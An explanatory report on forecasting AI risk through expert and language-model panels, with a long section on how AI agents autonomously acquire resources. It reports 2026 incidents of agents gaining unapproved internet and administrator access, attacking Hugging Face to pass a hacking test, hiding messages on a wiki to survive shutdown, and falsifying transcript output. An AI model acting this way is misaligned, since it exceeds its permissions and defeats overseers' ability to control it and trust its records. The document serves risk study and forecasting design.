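In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine took part. The ransomware model had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges, confidence levels and reasons, and then revise them after a workshop.

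The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the year's losses. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of losses. Because each run uses only one expert, it multiplies a pessimist's high estimates together rather than with other experts' lower ones. The result includes the possibility that one expert is right about everything, which would get very little probability if each run mixed experts.

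The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Some answers were hard to explain. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability.

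More experts would make these problems easier to spot and correct, but the nine models need thousands of estimates, so the researchers used a language model to produce the rest.

### Panels made of language models

Murray and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which had human estimates for comparison, the model's probabilities were within 6% of them on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 2.7% of the human figure (0.3³), even if every probability matched. In the study, the model's and the experts' estimates of how much AI increased total risk could differ by more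 than a factor of ten.

An AI system that can solve a harder task should help attackers at least as much as one that can't. People's estimates mostly followed this rule, but the model sometimes gave a lower estimate for the more capable system.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in late 2025 raised expected losses. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses appeared to fall, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and partly because it gave narrow ranges. For example, log-normal losses with a median of $1 million and a 95% quantile of $12 million have a mean of about $3.1 million. If an estimator keeps the median but lowers the 95% quantile to $3.4 million, the mean falls to $1.3 million. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

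*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) automates the whole Delphi procedure, using language models as both the panellists and the organiser. Each panellist gets the question, the evidence and a description of an expert to imitate. A three-round human study usually takes three to four months, but researchers can rerun the automated version whenever the evidence changes.

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz needed known quantities that the panel would have to work out, so they used the success rates of AI systems on three sets of hacking tasks. In each test, they hid one system's score, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. For panels built on the two most advanced models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Averaging the other systems'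 scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

The panel's success depended on knowing which AI systems it was judging. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three sets. In this setup, a negative correlation is normal for a panel that knows nothing, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. The drop is good evidence that the panel used relevant information and didn't just guess from the pattern of numbers.

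But these tests are easier than the questions for which a panel is most needed. The panellists had seen scores for similar systems on the same tasks, whereas nobody has comparable figures for nearly identical catastrophes. The tests also used a single round of answers, so they measure the knowledge of the underlying models and provide little evidence on whether the Delphi rounds help. Like people, the panellists were overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

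Lorenz and Fritz then used AI panels to repeat three human studies: SaferAI's malware pilot, its ransomware study, and a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The AI panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on open-ended counts and on forecasts for the distant future, where the human experts were also least certain.

One of the differences in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question. The researchers found the ambiguity by reading the panellists' reasons. When they clarified the question and ran it again, the new answers were consistent with the human ones. This is a valuable use of AI panels, because an analyst could test a draft question on language models many times at little cost and fix its ambiguities before putting it to the experts. The agreement after the correction is weaker evidence of accuracy, though, because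 the researchers had already seen the human answers when they decided what to clarify.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by language models. It reports the median forecast from four models that score highest on a general index of AI ability. It defines a catastrophe much as LEAP does.

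| Catastrophe caused by AI | AIRO's median | LEAP experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The median implies that the other two were between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was much closer to the human experts' than the other three were.

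The models' forecasts differ by a factor of five, whereas the median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended a factor of about 170 apart. The models' closer agreement is less reassuring than it would be among independent forecasters, because two of the four models come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic, and all of them have probably learned from much of the same text. That text includes people's published estimates of AI risk, so a model's forecast may resemble the experts' only because the model learned from their estimates. Companies also train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, which might shift the forecasts in either direction.

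A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of n panellists are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panellists.

| Panellists | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Nobody knows the correlation between these models' errors about catastrophes. If it is 0.8, a hundred models provide hardly more information than four, and four hardly more than one. Asking one model to play many experts probably helps even less, because every persona has the same knowledge and blind spots. The formula also applies to people, but a human panel can include a biologist and an intelligence officer who have spent their careers learning different things.

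The main argument for trusting the models is their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. For questions about the next few months, that may be reason enough to ask a model first. But a forecasting record can only include questions that already have answers, so it can't include any about 2050. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. If the same is true of language models, success on ForecastBench does little to show whether 6% or 2% is the better estimate.

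AI panels are fast enough to make comparisons that would exhaust a human panel. AIRO's models forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months, then forecast the risk again assuming faster progress than they had forecast. When capability was set at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The organisers can repeat the exercise whenever something important happens.

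A forecast that updates often is harder to interpret if the panel changes too. AIRO uses the highest-scoring models, so new releases will replace old ones. Suppose the four forecasts for 2050 are 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, and a new model that forecasts 2% replaces the one that forecast 6.5%. The median then falls from 6% to 3.75%, although nothing has happened to make a catastrophe less likely. To tell whether a change comes from new events or new models, the organisers could run the old panel alongside the new one for a few months.

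## Estimating the probability that AI systems acquire resources autonomously

Two experts can give very different answers to "Will AI acquire resources autonomously?" without disagreeing about anything. One who pictures an assistant buying train tickets might say 100%, and one who pictures an AI system with a billion dollars that no government can seize might say one in a million. The phrase covers at least four events:

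| Event | What happens | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised spending | An AI agent books a hotel with its user's card, within a limit the user set | Yes, routinely |
| Unapproved gain | An agent uses an account, a computer or money that nobody authorised it to use | Yes, many times |
| Lasting hold | An AI system keeps such resources for weeks, outside its developer's control | Arguably, for space on a website |
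| Unrecoverable holdings | An AI system holds money or computing power on a large scale, and people cannot get it back | No known case |

A single request can lead an AI system from authorised spending to a gain nobody approved. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and it booked him into classes months beyond the gym's normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation without anyone's approval, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

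### What happened in 2026

The best-documented unapproved gains happened at OpenAI, which was training and testing models that it meant to keep off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service not meant for messages |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that nobody approved |
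| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gain administrator-level access to several groups of them |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert starts the investigation that uncovers their activity |

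The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and they attacked Hugging Face to try to get a passing score. Staff of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's premises to examine the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services, including one to store data.

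Other developers and testers also found AI systems gaining resources. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude models had reached outside organisations' real systems in six of them, across three incidents. A setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was not. In one incident, Claude also tried and failed to obtain money, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. It recorded 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, Scientific American reports. In some cases, agents left behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

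METR had already listed 44 incidents by May in which agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepped their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more. It strengthened its controls in August, but on 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. None of these accounts describes an AI system getting money without approval.

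The closest case to lasting control of a resource involved a small German wiki, which OpenAI's agents used to store information and exchange messages. Some posts were about preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. When the administrator began deleting pages in June, one agent made a backup page that it expected to last longer (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes the posts). The episode lasted three months, according to Paubox's *OpenAI agent took over a small German wiki for three months*. A definition that counts any useful resource would include this episode, although wiki space is worth almost nothing and the administrator could delete the pages. The Hugging Face attack involved far more valuable resources but lasted only days, and it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

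People recovered control in all the cases described above. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control warning scale. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines Level 5 as the level at which corrective measures no longer work and there is large-scale harm. Its definition of "unauthorized resource acquisition" includes efforts to obtain resources, so Claude's failed attempt to get money counts, though it wouldn't under a definition that requires success.

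### The forecasts that already exist

Few people have given probabilities for any of these events, and most who did answered before 2026. Two of the five forecasts below come from the adversarial collaboration and the conditional-trees study. The other three come from the forecasting site Metaculus: *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, and *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024).

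| Question | Who answered | Answer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | The median pair from 22 participants, 2023 | 15% (sceptic) and 31.5% (concerned) | Deadline still ahead |
| Will AI systems make purchases on their own by 2030? | Eight superforecasters, 2022–23 | 35% | Depends on what counts as "on their own" |
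| When will an AI gain unauthorised access to systems outside its environment? | 14 forecasters, from May 2025 | Median July 2028 | Overtaken in July 2026 |
| Will an AI system be shut down for power-seeking before 2050? | 12 forecasters, 2024 | 70% | Arguably happened in July 2026 |
| When will the first model be capable of autonomous self-replication? | Two forecasters, from September 2024 | Median November 2026 | Median date has passed |

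The middle half of the forecast for unauthorised access ran from January 2027 to May 2030. The Hugging Face attack came about six months before the start of that range and almost exactly two years before the median, so anyone who planned around the median had about two years less to prepare than they expected. This doesn't show that the 14 forecasters were poorly calibrated, because they had given a 25% chance to a date before the end of January 2027.

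The question about power-seeking shows how loose wording can leave a question unclear even after it resolves. OpenAI did shut down a model after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. But the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the agents in the summer's incidents were focused on completing their tasks, with no broader goal. Forecasters who take "power-seeking" to mean gaining access and control would say the event has happened, while those who take it to mean wanting power for its own sake, or for a long-term plan, would say it hasn't. The 70% may combine forecasts based on both readings.

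A stricter version of the question, from the conditional-trees study, is ambiguous in a different way. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try "to disable or destroy an AI (costing >$5M)" after it acquires significant resources, hacks into systems or does something similar. If the $5 million refers to the AI, OpenAI's shutdown of a model comparable in scale to its largest public ones probably qualifies. If it refers to the attempt, the answer depends on whether the cost includes the training runs that OpenAI delayed. The study's eight superforecasters expected the answer to be 1.59% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI will cause human extinction. They had spent about a minute on each question, which was probably too little time to notice the ambiguity.

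Purchasing is also ambiguous. An agent that buys groceries every week within a budget makes purchases on its own in one sense, but its owner has authorised all of them. That is very different from an agent opening a bank account for itself without telling anyone. A forecast of 35% is low for buying groceries and might be high for secretly opening an account.

The adversarial collaboration's question requires an AI system to have three abilities, and the incidents of 2026 demonstrate only one, acquiring resources. "Avoiding shutdown" could mean starting a new copy on another rented server when somebody switches off the first, or it could mean continuing to run inside a secure data centre while its owners try to regain control, which is far harder. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that participants interpreted such ambiguities according to their general views. Those who expected AI to be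 dangerous might have imagined a system that resists powerful governments, while those who didn't might have imagined one that meets the criteria only technically. If so, the 15% and the 31.5% are estimates of different things. The question also concerns what evaluators find, so the answer could be no because nobody ran the right test.

The self-replication forecast has two respondents, so either could move the median by months. It also concerns capability, which a model may have long before anyone demonstrates it.

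None of these forecasts gives a probability that an AI system will retain lasting control of resources, or that people will be unable to recover them. Past cases are least helpful for estimating these two probabilities.

### Designing a study

A structured elicitation could leave out authorised spending and ask about the other three events. Each needs a threshold:

| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
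| Unapproved gain | An AI system uses an account, a computer or money that no authorised person gave it or approved |
| Lasting hold | It keeps computing power or money worth at least $10,000 for 30 days in a row without its developer being able to stop it or knowing that it should |
| Unrecoverable holdings | It holds at least $100 million worth, and a year after they start trying, the developer and the authorities have failed to recover it or cut off its use |

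The horizon is calendar year 2027, and for the last two events the hold must begin in that year. Three named investigators, none of whom works for an AI developer, decide whether a case counts. The organisers also settle borderline cases in advance. Failed attempts do not count, nor do thefts that a person directs an AI system to commit, because the person chose to acquire the resources. A gain caused by a misconfigured test does count, since carelessness is one of the ways such gains occur. The dollar thresholds are arbitrary, but everyone on the panel would be estimating the same event.

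Next, the organisers split the events into factors. Opportunity is the number of runs, meaning an agent working on one task, in which the agent could reach outside resources. Inclination is the chance that it tries to obtain some without approval, and capability is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Detection is the chance that somebody notices in time, and persistence is the chance that the system keeps what it gained. A final factor is needed for the rare holding that grows beyond recovery. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps, as in an event tree. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

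| Factor | Estimate | What remains in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 1 billion runs | 1 billion runs |
| Inclination | The agent tries in 1 run in 100,000 | 10,000 attempts |
| Capability | 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds | 10 unapproved gains |
| Detection | People miss 1 gain in 5 for at least a month | 2 undetected gains |
| Persistence | 1 undetected gain in 10 meets the threshold for a lasting hold | 0.2 lasting holds |
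| Growth | 1 lasting hold in 1,000 becomes unrecoverable | 0.0002 unrecoverable holdings |

The first three factors give one unapproved gain per hundred million runs, so a billion runs would produce ten on average. If the gains happen independently, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. It is therefore much more useful to ask experts how many unapproved gains there will be in 2027 than whether there will be any. An average of 0.2 lasting holds a year gives an 18% chance of at least one in a year. Only unrecoverable holdings, at 1 in 5,000, are a tail outcome, meaning one with a low probability and large consequences.

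The estimate of 1 in 5,000 is very uncertain. Developers can count runs from their records, but the other five factors rely partly or wholly on judgment. If each of the five is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, and the errors are independent and log-normal, the product is uncertain by a factor of 10^√5, or about 172. The estimate could then be anywhere from about 1 in 860,000 to 1 in 29. If the errors tended to go in the same direction, the range would be wider.

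### Evidence for the factors

The incidents give the panel some evidence, though most of it comes from unusual conditions. On inclination, Zvi reports in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. Cheating on a test is not the same as taking resources, but the Hugging Face attack began as an attempt to cheat.

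Inclination also seems to depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The organisers could ask for three estimates instead of one average: how often agents try to get around their limits when a task is impossible, how often they do so when it isn't, and how many tasks in ordinary use are impossible.

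Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists three conditions for one route to losing control: the developer uses the AI system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it tends to scheme, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. These correspond roughly to opportunity, capability and inclination. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been trying to get a passing score, which is roughly what the test rewarded. A panel that treated a hidden long-term goal as necessary would leave out the route that led to the largest incident so far. Such a goal may matter more for persistence, since an agent trying only to pass a test has little use for a server once the test is over.

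The record of detecting such incidents is poor. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unapproved internet access. OpenAI later disclosed, months after they happened, two incidents that it rated "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These cases show only how long detection took when it succeeded. No count includes the incidents that nobody has noticed, so the panel should estimate how many there are.

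### The panel, the test and the two rounds

A panel of about 15 people would be enough. Some should have investigated these incidents, for developers or for independent evaluators. Others should be specialists in cloud security, bank fraud and the recovery of stolen money. They may know little about AI, but they know how long an intruder usually keeps control of a server and how often the police get money back. Two or three superforecasters could check the reasoning and the arithmetic.

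The panel first answers about ten seed questions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, starting with six incidents. The organisers could ask how many reports OpenAI will publish in the first quarter of 2027, and how many days will pass between each incident and its discovery. Evaluators could also supply results they have not yet published, such as the number of test runs in a new batch that contain an unapproved gain. The figure of six in 141,006 would make a bad seed question because experts who have read the news will already know it.

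The experts answer the main questions using the IDEA protocol and hold the discussion in two separate groups, as in the malware study. In both private rounds, they estimate every factor as a number out of a fixed total, such as 100 million runs, and also estimate the frequency of each of the three events directly. An expert whose factors multiply to 1 in 5,000 but whose direct estimate is 1 in 50 has to explain the difference.

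The report should show each expert's results next to the averages. Here are three invented experts, the first of whom gave the factors above:

| Expected number per year | Anna | Ben | Carla | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved gains | 10 | 2 | 100 | 13 | 37 |
| Lasting holds | 0.2 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| Unrecoverable holdings | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.00027 | 0.033 |

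The two means differ by a factor of 3 for unapproved gains, 21 for lasting holds and 123 for unrecoverable holdings. On a chart, Carla's line would fall much less steeply than Ben's, as panellist C's did in the pipe-break study. Carla may think that an AI system with some computing power can earn enough to pay for more. If so, their disagreement depends mainly on that claim, which researchers could investigate directly without waiting for a disaster.

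The panel can also use the more frequent events to test the experts' reasoning about the rare one. Suppose investigators eventually discover half of all lasting holds. If Carla is right, they should find about five from 2027. The chance that they find none is 0.7% if Carla is right and 90% if Anna is right, so finding none would multiply the odds that Anna is right rather than Carla by about 134. It would hardly help the panel choose between Anna and Ben. The panel has to estimate the detection rate before the year begins, because Carla could otherwise explain the lack of cases by saying that investigators discover far fewer than half.

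### Problems that rivers and pipes don't pose

Unlike floods and pipe breaks, AI systems may change their behaviour in response to safeguards, so the intelligent-adversary objection to event trees applies again. OpenAI removed the agents' access in early July, and they regained it on the day the rebuilt service was ready. Suppose agents make ten unapproved gains a year, and a new safeguard blocks 90% of the routes they use. If the other factors stay fixed, the total falls to one a year. But if half of the blocked agents find another route, it falls only to 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5.

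The best approach is to ask conditional questions. The organisers can describe each safeguard and ask how many times agents would acquire resources with it in place, after they have had time to try alternatives. They can then test those forecasts by trying the safeguard on agents in a closed environment. Detection also needs conditional questions, because some agents interfered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found small pieces of deliberately false output in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An expert who assumes that the records are reliable may overestimate how quickly people would notice that an agent had gained lasting control of resources.

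AI capabilities also change much faster than rivers do. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same obstacle as the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A capability estimate based on those models would have been out of date by July. If an attempt's chance of success doubled every four months in the invented example, there would be about 34 gains over the year instead of ten, and the rate would reach 80 a year by the end.

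A shorter horizon helps, and so does repeating the study. The same panel could answer the same questions every three months, with only one or two new members at a time so that a change in the panel isn't mistaken for a change in the risk. Experts could also estimate the risk at particular levels of ability, for example assuming that the best model can finish a certain hacking task unaided. The organisers would then already have an estimate when a model reaches that level. The biorisk forecasts show the weakness of this approach, since AI passed the written test but helped novices less than forecasters expected. Repeating the elicitation would reveal such a mistake within months, although somebody might already have acted on it.

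Thousands of copies of one model can fail together, so a billion runs are not a billion independent trials. In the Hugging Face attack, about 58% of the agents that used the message board joined in, compared with at most 3.5% of all the agents launched. Some of that gap arose because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for the board, but the agents using it also shared what they had found and divided the work. If the ten unapproved gains expected each year come in bursts of 100, there is one burst every ten years on average. The chance of any unapproved gain in a given year is then about 9.5%, compared with more than 99.99% if the gains were independent, even though the average number is still ten.

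Dependence also makes the existing data weaker than they look. If Anthropic's six runs are treated as independent, the 95% range for the rate is about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. If only the three incidents are treated as independent, the range for the rate of incidents is about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. An AI panel could estimate the number of separate incidents and the number of agents in each, just as nuclear analysts treat common causes separately. The dozens of incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 suggest that unapproved gains are now frequent, even when each incident is counted only once. For unrecoverable holdings, the number of agents in the largest incident probably matters more than the number of incidents, because cooperating agents can do things that none could do alone.

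It is harder to say how far behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's rate of 10 runs in 122 is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006, but the two bodies counted different things under different conditions, neither of which resembles an assistant answering email. Applied to a billion runs a year, Anthropic's rate would give about 43,000 gains and the institute's would give 82 million runs with actions out of scope, whereas the invented example has ten. Many of the tests asked for hacking and ran without the usual safeguards, so they probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. Tests can also understate it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff used a model built for long tasks, new kinds of failure appeared that the company's tests had missed. Apollo Research also points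 out that a system which schemes is by definition trying to hide its intentions, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about it.

An audit of ordinary runs would be better evidence than any test. But by the rule of three, it would take 300 million independent runs without an unapproved gain to show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million. No team of people could read that many, so AI monitors would have to read most of them, and the panel would need to estimate how often the monitors miss a gain. Until such audits exist, experts could use the tests as a base case and estimate a ratio, as the pipe-break panel did. An expert might say that gains are a thousandth as common in ordinary use as in Anthropic's tests, with a range from a hundred-thousandth to a tenth. A regulator could use the width of that range to judge how valuable an audit would be.

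The last difficulty is that many of the people who know most about these incidents work for the companies that caused them. Employees may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but their salaries, shares and relationships with colleagues could bias their judgement. Independent investigators can have a milder conflict of interest. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

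Leaving out everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of its best-informed members, so it would be better to limit developers' employees to about a third of the panel, keep their employers from learning who gave which answers, and have someone other than a developer fund the study and choose the facilitator. Developers should give the whole panel the same incident records under a confidentiality agreement, so that employees can't support a low estimate with evidence nobody else can check. Seed questions would also help, because employees who consistently expect fewer incidents than later come to light will get poor calibration scores. If the employees' median still differs widely from everyone else's, the organisers should publish both.
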